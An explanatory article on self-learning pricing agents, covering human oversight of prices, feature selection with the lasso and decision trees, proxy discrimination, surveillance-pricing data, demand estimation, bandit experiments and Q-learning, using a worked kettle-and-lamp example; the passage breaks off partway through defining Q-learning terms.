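# Self-learning pricing agents and human oversight of prices

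## What is a self-learning pricing agent?

A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets a price. Some follow rules that a person wrote in advance. A self-learning pricing agent instead receives a goal, such as profit over a season, and works out its own pricing policy from data and the results of earlier prices. Hotels and airlines have priced with written rules for decades, as the economists Calzolari and Hanspach note in *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (2024). More recently, small sellers on Amazon have been able to rent tools that reprice thousands of products within minutes, and no one at the firm has to see a price before a customer does.

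### One kettle, three ways to price it

Suppose a shop buys a kettle for €20 and sells it online for €30. In the first set-up, a manager chooses the €30 after looking at the purchase cost, a few rivals' websites and last year's sales. The price stays the same until the manager has time to review it, which can take a while. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) describes a company with gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that changed its prices only twice a year. The data cover 225 of its shops. The managers could see that their prices lagged behind seasons, costs and tastes, but deciding on new prices and printing new tags took too much labour to do more often.

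The second set-up is rule-based pricing. The manager tells the software to stay €1 below the cheapest rival but never go below cost plus €5. If the cheapest rival charges €29, the kettle goes to €28. If that rival drops to €25.50, the floor keeps the kettle at €25. The software applies the rule at any hour, and anyone who knows the rule and the rival's price can work out the result in advance. Some commercial rules are more elaborate, such as those that undercut rivals step by step until they reach a floor and then jump back to a high price. However much data such a rule uses, a person designed every response, and the behaviour changes only when a person rewrites the rule. One weakness of the kettle's rule is that it takes no account of customers. It charges €28 even if buyers would have paid €32 because this shop delivers faster.

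In the third set-up, the shop connects the software to its sales and stock records and states an *objective*, the quantity to maximise, but nobody writes rules for how the price should respond to anything. The model's inputs, called *features*, are the number of kettles in stock, the hour of the day and the cheapest rival's price. The model uses past sales to estimate its *parameters*, the numbers that link those features and the price to demand. One of them measures *price elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity sold when the price changes by 1%.

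If the shop sells 100 kettles a week at €30 and the estimated elasticity is −2, a 10% rise to €33 would cut sales by about 20%, to 80 kettles. Weekly profit would rise from €1,000 (€10 on each of 100 kettles) to €1,040 (€13 on each of 80), so a system that maximises profit would raise the price. With an elasticity of −4, sales would fall to 60 and profit to €780, so the system would not make that increase.

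The choice of objective can matter as much as the estimate. If the elasticity is again −2 but the system is set to maximise revenue, it cuts the price, although the same data led the other system to raise it. The shop takes €3,000 a week at €30 and only €2,640 at €33, but at €27 it would sell about 120 kettles and take €3,240. Calzolari and Hanspach found that vendors advertise tools for revenue and stock targets as well as for profit. One product, BQool, lets sellers choose strategies ranging from maximum turnover to maximum profit per unit.

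Sales records show how customers respond only to prices the shop has charged. If the kettle has cost €30 all year, the records don't show how many would sell at €33. The software can find out through *exploration*, which means charging a price to learn how customers respond rather than because it looks like the best price now. Italy's competition authority reported in *Pricing Algorithms in Passenger Air Transport on Domestic Routes* (2025) that some airlines run similar experiments, offering two or more prices for the same flight at the same time and assigning them to users at random to estimate elasticity. Bad trial prices lose money, which is one reason developers often train part of a system in a simulated market first. How often to explore and how quickly new sales should outweigh old ones are *hyperparameters*, settings that govern how the model learns. A person or an automated search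 chooses them.

Most shops would want to set *guardrails*, which are fixed limits on what the algorithm may do, such as a minimum price of €25, a maximum of €40 and at most one change a day. When the gift-shop company moved to electronic shelf labels and automated pricing, its managers added guardrails on overnight changes, price gaps between comparable products, maximum and minimum prices, price endings and the number of changes per week. An *override* is when a person replaces the algorithm's price with another. For example, the manager sees €34 on the screen, has heard that a bad review of the kettle is coming out tomorrow, and types in €28.

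A pricing rule gives the same price whenever the inputs are the same, unless someone edits it, whereas a self-learning agent may charge €31 in March and €34 in June under identical conditions because the sales in between have changed its parameters. Canada's Competition Bureau says in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) that the reasoning behind an AI-driven price is often hard to follow. Self-learning tools vary considerably. They may consider profit over a long period or only from the next sale, and they may experiment heavily or hardly at all. Some start with built-in knowledge, such as the fact that demand tends to rise when prices fall, while others start with no knowledge of the market.

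Self-learning pricing can be confused with dynamic pricing and personalised pricing. Dynamic pricing means prices that change with market conditions such as demand, stock or the weather. Personalised pricing means prices set for a person or group using personal data. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in several laws. Both terms describe what a price depends on, and neither implies learning. For example, a rule that gives loyalty-card holders 5% off is personalised but involves no learning. A self-learning agent may also set the price of kettles without using any data about individual buyers.

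### Degrees of human control

Any of this software can either recommend a price or change the price itself. Definitions of algorithmic pricing differ on whether both count. Spann and colleagues define it as the use of programs to automate the setting of prices, whereas the Competition Bureau includes programs that suggest a price to a human decision-maker.

A person is *in the loop* when they approve each decision. The Indian newspaper Financial Express describes an electronics shop in Bengaluru whose owner has connected AI agents to his billing and inventory software. When a customer asks about a television, the agents compare the online price with the shop's purchase cost, distributor offers and available margin, then suggest a quote that keeps at least the shop's minimum margin. The owner still talks to the customer and can name a different price. At large Indian retailers with many stores,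 the people in the loop are head-office staff, who make and approve the pricing decisions.

A person is *on the loop* when the software acts and the person watches and can step in. Airline pricing often works somewhat like this, since analysts can manually intervene in the systems that adjust fares. According to the Italian authority, how often and by what means they intervene varies considerably between airlines.

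*Out of the loop* means that a person takes no part in the decision. Fast software makes this more likely. Calzolari and Hanspach found speed claims for 50 tools, with a median of 30 price changes an hour, and many vendors promised "instant" repricing. Amazon and other marketplaces may limit how often prices change, so sellers will not always get the advertised speed. Still, a shop with 1,000 products and up to 30 changes an hour for each would have up to 30,000 prices an hour to approve, more than any pricing team could read.

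These labels apply to individual prices. Even in a shop where nobody approves or watches prices, somebody chose the objective, connected the data and set the guardrails, so the labels are hard to apply in practice. Spann and colleagues present the gift-shop managers' constraints as a way of keeping a "human in the loop", but setting limits in advance gives a manager weaker control than approving each price, because the software can still pick a price within those limits that the manager would have refused.

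### How common are they?

Nobody has counted the self-learning pricing agents in use across an economy. The closest thing is Calzolari and Hanspach's catalogue of tools on sale that can change online sellers' prices on their own. It lists 185 tools from 130 firms and records the features that vendors advertised. Vendors described 50 of the tools (27%) as self-learning and roughly 55% as using AI.

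All of these are sellers' claims. The code is proprietary, and the two economists did not see it. They warn that some vendors may exaggerate and that marketers may not use "self-learning" the way researchers do. They collected the data in October 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the share could be quite different today. The 27% is also a share of products, which gives little indication of how many sellers use them, since one tool may have ten customers and another ten thousand.

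Cost probably held some sellers back. Among vendors that published their fees, the mean monthly fee for a large shop was about €1,970 for tools in the AI or self-learning group and about €340 for simpler ones. The medians were €618 and €195. Managers' reluctance is another obstacle. Spann and colleagues surveyed pricing managers, with 71 usable replies, and found that reluctance was associated with worries about opaque systems and losing control over prices. Kevin Bright, a former head of pricing for Europe at the consultancy McKinsey, told them that most models are simpler than they could be because decision-makers want to recognise the variables they would have used themselves.

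More recent figures cover pricing algorithms in general. The Bank of England surveyed more than 1,600 UK firms over the three months to January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel (2026) report in *This time it's personal* that 21% used what the Bank calls market-responsive pricing, meaning algorithms, with or without AI, that adjust prices in response to data on demand, capacity or competitors. Firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. This category includes both the second and third set-ups in the kettle example, so it counts a shop whose software tracks a rival's price even if the software doesn't learn.

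Adams, Liu and Miller measured the use of AI for pricing in the United States indirectly in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin of January 2026. Firms do not publicly report whether they price with AI, so the economists counted job adverts that mention both pricing and AI skills. The AI share of pricing jobs rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, while pricing jobs' share of all jobs fell by more than a third. Firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to adopt. The adverts are evidence that a firm wants people with these skills, but not of what its software later does or who approves its prices. Deloitte, which advises other companies, posted the most such adverts.

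The biggest gap in the evidence concerns systems that large firms build for themselves. Calzolari and Hanspach left out in-house and fully bespoke software, and Lombardelli and Patel note that firms guard their pricing strategies closely. Watching prices from outside doesn't fill the gap either, because simple rules can produce the patterns that researchers treat as signs of algorithmic pricing.

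A regulator can ask firms directly how they set prices, as the Italian authority did with airlines that fly between the mainland and Sicily or Sardinia. It found in December 2025 that the airlines' systems still relied largely on fare classes that management defines in advance, with software allocating tickets to a class according to demand and how full the plane is. Machine learning was not widely used, although some carriers were testing it on a limited scale. Each carrier runs the same system on all its routes, so the findings apply to their other routes too, but they cover only one industry and may soon be out of date. They are still a good reason not to assume that fast-moving prices at a large firm come from a self-learning agent.

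### The benefits that authorities recognise

In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that algorithmic pricing can have benefits. Software processes complex data much faster than people can, so firms can adjust prices in real time. Automation reduces human error and lowers costs. It can also make it easier for new firms to enter a market, which may increase competition. Prices that respond quickly to changes in supply and demand, including supply chain disruptions, may make markets more efficient. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) is mainly about risks, but it also records that G7 competition authorities recognise many efficiency gains.

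Some of the gain comes from selling goods and using capacity that would otherwise go to waste. A dry-fruit shop in Bengaluru uses AI agents that factor in when each batch arrived and what it cost, so that older stock can sell at a deeper discount before it expires. Lombardelli and Patel make the same argument about airline seats and ride-hailing, where flexible prices match supply to demand and leave less capacity idle. They also offer a rough check on the fear that such pricing raises prices across the board. The share of UK hotel room rates that change at least monthly rose from around 15% in 2005 to roughly 80%, yet hotel prices rose broadly in line with those of less dynamic services over the same period. This average can hide large differences between customers, and it does not distinguish hotels that use learning systems from hotels that use rules.

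Most of these benefits come from automation, and the kettle's written rule would provide many of them. Learning is useful in particular because markets change. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that a seller must recalculate its best strategy when demand and supply shift, which calls for software that adapts. A fixed rule works badly in situations its author did not foresee, while a self-learning agent can adjust to them, though it will try some bad prices along the way. It can also adjust to the behaviour of rival sellers' software, which is why people worry about algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms keep prices above the competitive level with or without an agreement between their owners.

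## How does a pricing model decide which information counts?

The kettle shop's software had only three features. A large online shop could give its software thousands, including the season, the customer's postcode and device, and how far down the page they have scrolled. Most of these have little to do with how many kettles people buy. But with enough of them, some will match past sales by coincidence, and the model will fit the old records closely while predicting new sales badly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. *Feature selection* means cutting the list down to the inputs that improve predictions, and a self-learning system does much of this automatically.

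### From a long list to a short one

People first assemble the candidate information in a table, with one row for each past sale or visit and one column for each piece of information. They then choose a demand model, a formula that predicts sales from the price and the columns. As the software fits the formula to the table, a built-in rule drops the columns that don't improve the predictions enough. Finally, the software tests the fitted model on *held-out data*, records it did not use for fitting, where an overfitted model will do poorly.

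One common rule is the *lasso*, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It finds the coefficients β that make this quantity as small as possible:

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y is the list of past outcomes, such as units sold, X is the table of features, and β holds one coefficient for each feature. The first term is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by the penalty λ, a hyperparameter. The larger λ is, the more a feature has to improve the predictions to keep a nonzero coefficient. A feature with a coefficient of zero doesn't affect predicted demand, so it doesn't affect the price.

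A pricing model might use season, postcode (city or countryside) and device (phone or computer) as features. Assume that these are uncorrelated with one another and standardised to the same scale (here, the squares in each column add up to 1). For each feature, the lasso then takes the coefficient that would fit the data best without a penalty and moves it towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero.

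| Feature | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Device | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Postcode illustrates why. When features are uncorrelated, each one adds a separate term to the objective being minimized, and the term for postcode is ½(0.25 − β)² + λ|β|. At λ = 0.1, this term is 0.025 for a coefficient of 0.25 and about 0.031 for a coefficient of zero, but it reaches its minimum of 0.020 at 0.15. At λ = 0.3, it is still about 0.031 at zero but rises to 0.075 at 0.25, and no coefficient does better than zero. So two people looking at the same kettle on the same day could see different prices at the lower penalty because one of them lives in the city, but they would see the same price at the higher penalty.

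Software usually picks λ by *cross-validation*. It divides the past sales into, for example, ten parts, fits the model on nine and predicts the tenth, then repeats this until it has predicted every part. It does this for each candidate value of λ and keeps the one with the smallest average error. Because the software judges λ only by accuracy, if λ = 0.1 predicts the held-out sales slightly better than λ = 0.3, postcode affects the price without anyone having to look at its coefficient.

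Features in real data overlap, which makes the lasso's selection less predictable. A customer's postcode and income, for example, carry some of the same information, and the lasso may keep one and drop the other because of small chance variations in the sample.

### Feature selection at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) documented this process at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment site that charges employers a monthly fee. Employers answer questions about themselves and the job before they see a price, and their answers yielded thousands of candidate features. Dubé and Misra used simple regressions to cut these to 12 variables, including the job's location, the type of company and whether the job came with medical insurance. Splitting each variable into yes-or-no columns produced 133 features. Each feature could affect both an employer's general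 willingness to buy and its sensitivity to price, so the model had 266 coefficients in addition to the basic ones.

To get clean data, ZipRecruiter randomly assigned each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra then ran the lasso on 100 random resamples of the results. It kept between 58 and 188 features, depending on the resample. The features it kept in more than 90% of the resamples were a mixed group, including "job in British Columbia", "staffing agency" and whether the employer required a résumé. The economists see this as a reason to let an algorithm select the features, since no manager would have come up with that list. The variation across resamples is also a reason for caution about any single feature, because many would enter or leave the model with a different sample of customers.

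The model without selection correctly predicted 70.3% of held-out employers' purchase decisions, and the lasso predicted 76.9%. But only about 23% of employers bought, averaged over the ten prices, so if the ten groups were similar in size, always predicting no purchase would have been right about 77% of the time. The lasso corrected the overfitting, but this test can't show that the features it kept were good predictors. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the economists tried the recommended prices on new customers and confirmed the predicted gains in profit.

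The recommended prices ranged from $126 to $6,292 a month, and about a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to consider anything over $499. With prices capped at $499, expected revenue per customer was 8% higher than under the best single price, compared with 19% higher without the cap.

### Why sellers can afford a long list

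A seller who doesn't know which features matter will make some pricing mistakes while finding out. In *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions*, Javanmard and Nazerzadeh (2016) worked out how much those mistakes cost. In the basic version of their model, a customer values a product at θ·x + α + z, where x lists the product's features, θ holds the unknown coefficients, α is a constant and z is random noise. The seller posts a price and sees only whether the customer buys. Only *s* of the *d* candidate features have any effect, and the seller doesn't know which.

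Their algorithm divides time into episodes, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each episode, it estimates the coefficients from the previous episode's sales, with the same kind of penalty as the lasso. It then charges whatever price would be best if those estimates were correct. The two researchers measure its performance by *regret*, the expected revenue lost compared with a seller who knew the true coefficients from the beginning. Over *T* sales periods, regret grows no faster than *s* · log *d* · log *T*.

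The bound on lost revenue grows in proportion to log *d*, so going from 100 candidate features to 10,000 only doubles it. The method can work even with more candidate features than past sales, as long as few of the features matter. By this reasoning, a firm has little to lose by recording everything it can and letting the penalty screen out the features that don't matter.

Ban and Keskin (2021), in *Personalized dynamic pricing with machine learning*, reached a similar result for prices that vary by customer, where sensitivity to price also depends on the customer's features. Regret under their policy is of order *s*√*T* · log *T* if the seller knows which features matter, and *s*√*T* · (log *d* + log *T*) if the seller doesn't, so not knowing adds only the log *d* term. They also estimated from an American online car-loan company's past data that the policy would have raised expected revenue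 by 47% over six months, though the lender did not charge those prices.

These guarantees depend on assumptions that a real shop may not meet. Javanmard and Nazerzadeh assume that the seller knows the statistical distribution of the noise in customers' valuations and that the mix of products doesn't change over time. Both results also assume that the seller has the right general formula for demand. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019) show in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* that with the wrong formula, estimates of price sensitivity can stay biased however much data the seller collects. More flexible systems may have no guarantee at all. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that algorithms that learn by trial and error can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

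### Combinations that nobody named

The lasso can only keep or drop columns that are in the table. Suppose 3% of all the kettle shop's visitors buy at €30, but 9% of those on phones after 10 pm do. The lasso will miss this pattern unless someone has added a column for "phone and after 10 pm".

A *decision tree* can find it without that column. The software tries every feature and every possible cut-off, and splits past visits into two groups at the point that most improves the predictions. It then splits each group the same way. The first split might separate phones from computers, and the best split among phone users could be at 10 pm. Late-night phone users then have their own demand forecast, and potentially their own price, although nobody thought of them as a group. A feature that never produces the best split drops out of the model. *Boosted trees* add up many small trees, each fitted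 to the errors left by the earlier ones, so one price can reflect hundreds of overlapping groups that a customer belongs to.

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple curve, and the next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. Training adjusts all the weights together. An input rarely disappears completely, and the quantities in the middle layers have no names. A related technique is the *embedding*, a short list of numbers that software learns for each item. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, gave every home on the rental site Airbnb 16 such numbers, learned from the order in which people looked at homes during a search. They used the numbers to group similar homes for experiments, not to set prices, but a pricing model could easily take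 them as inputs.

Some pricing algorithms learn efficiently by compressing products into a few hidden features. Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, argue that this makes it hard to say what a price depends on. They propose a model in which the price is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute, so anyone can see how much each attribute adds.

### How Airbnb's price suggestions developed

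Airbnb has published more than most companies about how its pricing model works. Hosts set their own prices, and Airbnb suggests what to charge. The detailed accounts date from 2015 to 2018 and don't describe the current system, but they show the company moving from features that staff picked to features that software weighted and built.

In *The Secret of Airbnb's Pricing Algorithm* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Dan Hill, then a product lead at Airbnb, described how staff chose the information for early versions of the algorithm. They started with every measurable attribute of a home and looked for those that correlated most strongly with what guests paid. They settled on the number of people it sleeps, whether guests get the whole place or a private room, the type of property and the number of reviews. The effect of reviews surprised them, particularly the difference between having none and having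 one.

Location was harder to account for. The first versions compared each home with others inside a widening circle, which worked badly near rivers because prices can differ between the two banks. For one October weekend, the suggested price for a basic private room in Greenwich was $130 a night, while a similar room across the Thames was $60. Airbnb therefore had a cartographer draw the boundaries of neighbourhoods in its top cities. Later the software drew its own boundaries from bookings and price differences, and found small neighbourhoods that staff hadn't known about.

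By 2015 Airbnb's model used hundreds of attributes and adjusted their weights as it compared its suggestions with actual bookings. Airbnb's engineers wrote that the model had hundreds of thousands of interacting parameters. Staff could see the factors and weights behind each suggestion and sometimes stepped in. They knew, for example, that a home in Seattle without Wi-Fi would hardly ever get booked, so they put that into the model instead of waiting for it to learn. Engineers could also enter their expectations before training, such as that demand falls as the price rises, and the model would then correct them using the data.

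*Customized regression model for Airbnb dynamic pricing* (Ye, Qian and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that had been running for more than a year. In the first of the system's three stages, boosted trees estimate the probability that someone will book a given home on a given night. Each market has its own model, which uses features of the home (size, amenities, reviews), the date (season, day of the week, days left until the night) and local supply and demand (homes available nearby, searches, page views).

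Airbnb first tried calculating the booking probability at many prices and suggesting the price with the highest expected revenue. In live tests, this often failed to maximise hosts' revenue because the estimated demand curves weren't accurate enough for individual homes and nights. So the second stage starts from the host's own price and moves it up or down. The size of the move depends on the booking probability, a score for local demand and two parameters that the software learns separately for each of more than four million homes. The third stage adjusts the result for special events and the host's goals.

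Training the second stage required a definition of a good suggestion. Nobody knows the correct price for a night in someone's spare room, so a few engineers agreed on a standard based on what they could observe, and the software learned millions of parameters against it. If a guest booked at €100, a suggestion between €100 and €120 counts as correct, while one of €90 counts as a €10 error because the host would have lost money. If nobody booked at €100, anything from €80 to €100 counts as correct. The €80 and €120 are illustrations; constants in the model set the actual limits.

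A host's control over prices depends on the tool they use. Holtz and colleagues explain that Price Tips and Smart Pricing, both launched in 2015, use the same model. The host has to accept each price from Price Tips, while Smart Pricing automatically applies new prices within limits the host sets, such as a minimum and a maximum.

### What people still choose

Software like this chooses its own features in one part of the process. At ZipRecruiter, nobody decided that jobs in British Columbia should affect the price, and at Airbnb, nobody drew the small neighbourhoods that the software found.

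People still made most of the other decisions. They chose what data to collect, which at ZipRecruiter meant writing the questions on the registration form. They also chose which variables the model could select from. Dubé and Misra used only information that employers had knowingly provided and left out data from tracking them, such as through cookies.

The class of model was another human choice, and it can matter a great deal. In *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, Wu and Schmierer (2024) explain how they measure Airbnb guests' sensitivity to price. They chose a standard formula from economics, grouped homes into broader "products" to make the calculation manageable, and decided which price changes to treat as unrelated to demand. When the model's estimates came out slightly higher than experimental results, they scaled the estimates down. People also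 choose the objective, and Airbnb's engineers replaced their first one when it worked badly.

The phrase fits neural networks somewhat better. If a firm feeds in raw clicks or photographs, the network builds the useful features itself, and the staff may not be able to list them. Even then, someone decided to record the clicks. In the lasso example, a firm could truthfully say that nobody decided city customers should pay a different price, but someone did put postcode on the list of inputs.

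### Why deleting a trait does not delete its influence

A firm that doesn't want its prices to depend on ethnicity, sex or religion might leave those columns out of its data. This often fails because other features act as *proxies*, which carry much of the same information. Suppose the kettle shop delivers to two postcodes of equal size, North and South. Group A makes up 80% of the people in North and 20% in South, and everyone else belongs to group B. The software has no data on groups, but it charges €32 in North and €28 in South because people in North buy more readily at high prices. On average the shop then quotes group A €31.20 and group B €28.80, a difference of €2.40.

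Deleting the trait can even make the proxy more important. If demand differs between the two groups but postcode itself makes no difference, a model with both columns would give postcode a coefficient close to zero. Without the group column, postcode becomes the best remaining clue, so its coefficient grows. If the shop deletes postcode too, the software may recover some of the same information from the customer's language setting, device and shopping hours. Trees and neural networks are especially good at this because they can combine several weak clues, none of which looks like a proxy on its own. A firm that never records ethnicity also can't check its prices for ethnic differences unless it gets that data elsewhere.

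Personalised pricing at ZipRecruiter, whose customers were businesses, tended to favour smaller firms. The typical company with a high willingness to pay had about 20 employees, compared with 10 for one with a low willingness to pay. Company size and staff benefits were the features most closely related to getting a price below $327, the best single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less than that, but customers as a whole would have been worse off because the rest would have paid much more.

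Human sellers also use proxies. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by the economist John List, who found that sports-card dealers treated a customer's minority status as a clue to what they would pay. Sagl, however, found that a wide range of customer demographics, including income, explained only 0.5% of the variation in car dealers' prices after accounting for differences between the cars. Dealers seemed to learn much more from test drives, conversations and credit scores. Customers could still care about a price gap that explains so little of the variation. If prices for the same item typically vary by about €14 either side of the average, a €2 difference between two equally large groups would account for 0.5% of the variation.

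None of these studies measured how much the prices a self-learning agent charges differ by ethnicity or sex. Dubé and Misra did test the effect of giving a firm fewer features, and their results suggest that deleting data doesn't always protect customers. Every version of personalised pricing left customers as a whole worse off than the best single price, but in several cases removing features from the model made them even worse off.

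### What data sellers can use

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to hand over information about products that use personal data to set targeted prices. Its staff published first findings in January 2025 as *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries*, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. These six supply tools to other businesses and together had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos.

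Some of the data was what any shop would have, such as past sales, store locations and competitors' prices. Other tools collected information about individuals, including their location, device, browser and language setting. They could also record small actions on a website, such as highlighting a product's name with the mouse, scrolling down a page or watching part of a video. Clients could add details they already had, such as a customer's birthday or gender, and data from loyalty schemes, booking systems and data brokers. Some tools merged all of this into a single profile, linked to a browser cookie or an email address, and kept adding to it as the person shopped online and in stores.

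Companies can also use the data to infer things that customers never told them. The FTC's staff suggest that sorting products from cheapest to most expensive, or leaving something in the basket without buying it, could be a sign of someone's finances, intentions or emotional state. A company might infer that a parent who chooses fast delivery for infant formula is in a hurry and won't compare prices. The documents did not include a full explanation of how the tools made some of their inferences.

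Several of the examples involve likely proxies for protected traits. A bank's website could offer different credit cards to a visitor in the United States whose browser is set to Spanish. A tool could use sales of halal meat to help set prices for a group of stores. These examples illustrate what the tools make possible, and the staff did not report that a particular company had done either.

The findings on prices are weaker than those on data. Vendors said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2–5% or margins by 1–4%, but the FTC staff had reached no firm conclusion about the effect on prices. Some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The commissioners voted three to two to release the findings, according to the FTC's announcement. Ferguson, who dissented, argued that the staff should have finished the study and issued a final report based on the facts.

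Many of the tools leave the listed price alone and change who gets a discount or which products appear first. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy works out which regular customers would buy a medicine anyway and leaves them out of a promotion, while occasional customers get a discount code. Those regular customers pay more even though the listed price is the same for everyone.

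## How does it set its parameters and keep learning?

After choosing its features, the software has to estimate how strongly each one affects sales. For pricing, the estimate that matters most is the effect of the price itself. Suppose the kettle shop also sells a desk lamp that costs it €10, and that weekly sales follow a straight line:

q = a − bp

Here *q* is the number of lamps the shop sells, *p* is the price, *a* is the number customers would take if lamps were free, and *b* is the number of sales the shop loses for each extra euro. With a unit cost of *c*, weekly profit is (p − c)(a − bp), which peaks at

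p = a/(2b) + c/2

If a = 100, b = 2 and c = 10, the best price is €30. The shop sells 40 lamps, makes €20 on each and earns €800 a week.

If the software estimates *a* correctly but puts *b* at 1.5, it charges €38.33. Customers still follow the true line, so the shop sells about 23 lamps and earns about €661. An equal error in the other direction costs the shop much less. With *b* at 2.5, the software charges €25 and the shop earns €750.

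Sales would soon reveal this mistake. At €38.33 the software predicts sales of 42 or 43 lamps, but the shop sells 23. The next time the software fits the line, the new sales will move its estimate of *b* back towards 2. Other errors last much longer because nothing in the records contradicts them.

### Errors that more data won't fix

One common cause is that people raised prices when they expected high demand. Suppose the lamp's demand line shifts up to q = 120 − 2p in December, and the shop's former manager knew this. The manager charged €30 in ordinary weeks and sold 40 lamps, then charged €35 in December and sold 50. Each price was the best one for its season. But software that fits a single line to these records will find that sales rose by two lamps for each extra euro, and it will raise the price to the highest level the guardrails allow.

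Adding the season as a feature doesn't solve the problem here, because the shop has charged only one price in each season. Its records can't show how a different December price would have affected sales. The software needs prices that varied for reasons unrelated to demand, such as the test prices ZipRecruiter assigned at random.

The straight line may also be the wrong shape. If a rival sells the same lamp for €32, the shop's sales might follow the line up to that price and then fall sharply, and a model with no data on the rival can't predict the drop. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, count a wrong model form and missing information about competitors among the common pitfalls of pricing software. In their example, a petrol station's software may not receive the prices of other local stations unless the owner pays for a service that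 supplies them. They also list contaminated data, meaning records with reporting or measurement errors. If the lamp was out of stock for three days and the records show zero sales at €28, the software will treat €28 as an unpopular price.

A form of price-response model that fits well now may fit badly later. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) compared two versions, one using raw values and the other logarithms, over six time windows on an online sales platform. The logarithmic version fitted better in four windows and the raw version in the other two.

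### How a wrong price can seem right

Suppose the software estimates the lamp's demand as q = 72 − 1.2p. Under that estimate, the most profitable price is €35, with 30 predicted sales a week. The true demand, q = 100 − 2p, also gives 30 sales at €35. Weekly sales therefore roughly match the prediction, so the software keeps its estimates, and the shop earns €750 a week when it could earn €800. The shop would have to charge a different price to discover the error, because €35 is the only price at which the two lines give the same sales.

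Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, studied a seller who never experiments with prices. After each period, the seller updates its estimates of demand and charges the price that would be best if they were correct. Den Boer and Zwart proved that if demand falls in a straight line as price rises, and random variation in sales is normally distributed, there is some chance that the seller never reaches the best price.

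The proof covers a narrow case in which, from the third period onwards, the price sticks at the highest level the seller allows. Den Boer and Zwart concede that this may be very unlikely, and that a manager who noticed it would raise the limit. Their simulations suggest a wider problem, because the price can also settle inside the allowed range, where nothing looks wrong. It seems always to settle at least slightly away from the best price. The loss depends on the distance, and a lamp priced at €30.50 would lose the shop only 50 cents a week.

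Their remedy is to forbid prices too close to the average of all prices so far. If the price that looks best falls inside this "taboo interval", the software charges the best price outside it. The interval shrinks as data accumulate. Under this policy the estimates eventually reach the true values, and the total expected loss over *T* periods grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so the average loss per period keeps falling. This guarantee assumes that *a* and *b* never change. If they change after the experiments have almost stopped, the seller will be slow to notice.

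### Experimenting with a bandit

The taboo interval forces the software to vary its prices, regardless of how much data it has on each one. *Bandit* methods take that into account. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them must choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying the others to learn more about them. Pricing software faces the same choice, with each possible price as a machine.

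*Thompson sampling* is a widely used bandit method. Suppose 100 visitors have seen the lamp at €30 and 12 have bought it, while 20 have seen it at €35 and one has bought it. The average profit per visitor is €2.40 at the lower price and €1.25 at the higher one. A seller who looked only at these averages would give up on €35 on the evidence of just 20 visitors. If the software started by treating all purchase rates as equally likely, the plausible range for the rate is now about 7–20% at €30 and 1–24% at €35.

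For the next visitor, the software draws a purchase rate at random for each price, with more plausible rates more likely to be drawn. It then charges the price that would earn the most if those rates were true. If it draws 11% for €30 and 10% for €35, the expected profits are €2.20 and €2.50, so the visitor sees €35. The software records whether the visitor buys, which slightly narrows the range of plausible rates for that price. It therefore experiments less as evidence accumulates. If the rates are still 12% and 5% after 1,000 visitors have seen each price, it will almost never charge €35.

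*Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018) describes how a large e-commerce website tried a version of this method. That version brought in more revenue than algorithms that only learned passively from past sales.

Learning can still be slow when there are few sales, as with a holiday flat, which has at most one booking a night. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) presents a bandit that proposes a price adjustment for each night. A property manager accepts or overrides the proposal, and those decisions also affect what data the bandit gets. The bandit would need about 150 booked nights to get through its initial learning period from scratch, but starting with the property's past records cut this to about 30. The evidence comes from 1,461 nights of real rental data.

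### Q-learning

The bandit above judges a price by what the next visitor does. But today's price can also affect next month's profit, for instance if a discount in November leaves the shop with no lamps to sell in December. *Q-learning* tries to take such effects into account. It keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and price. Each value, written Q(s,a), estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period, the software updates one entry:

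Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

- *s* is the state, meaning what the software observes before it sets the price, such as the stock level and the month.
- *a* is the action, which here is the price it charges (and no longer the *a* of the demand line).
- π is the profit in that period.
- *s′* is the state in the next period, *a′* is any price the software could charge then, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for that state.
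- α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far one result moves the old value.
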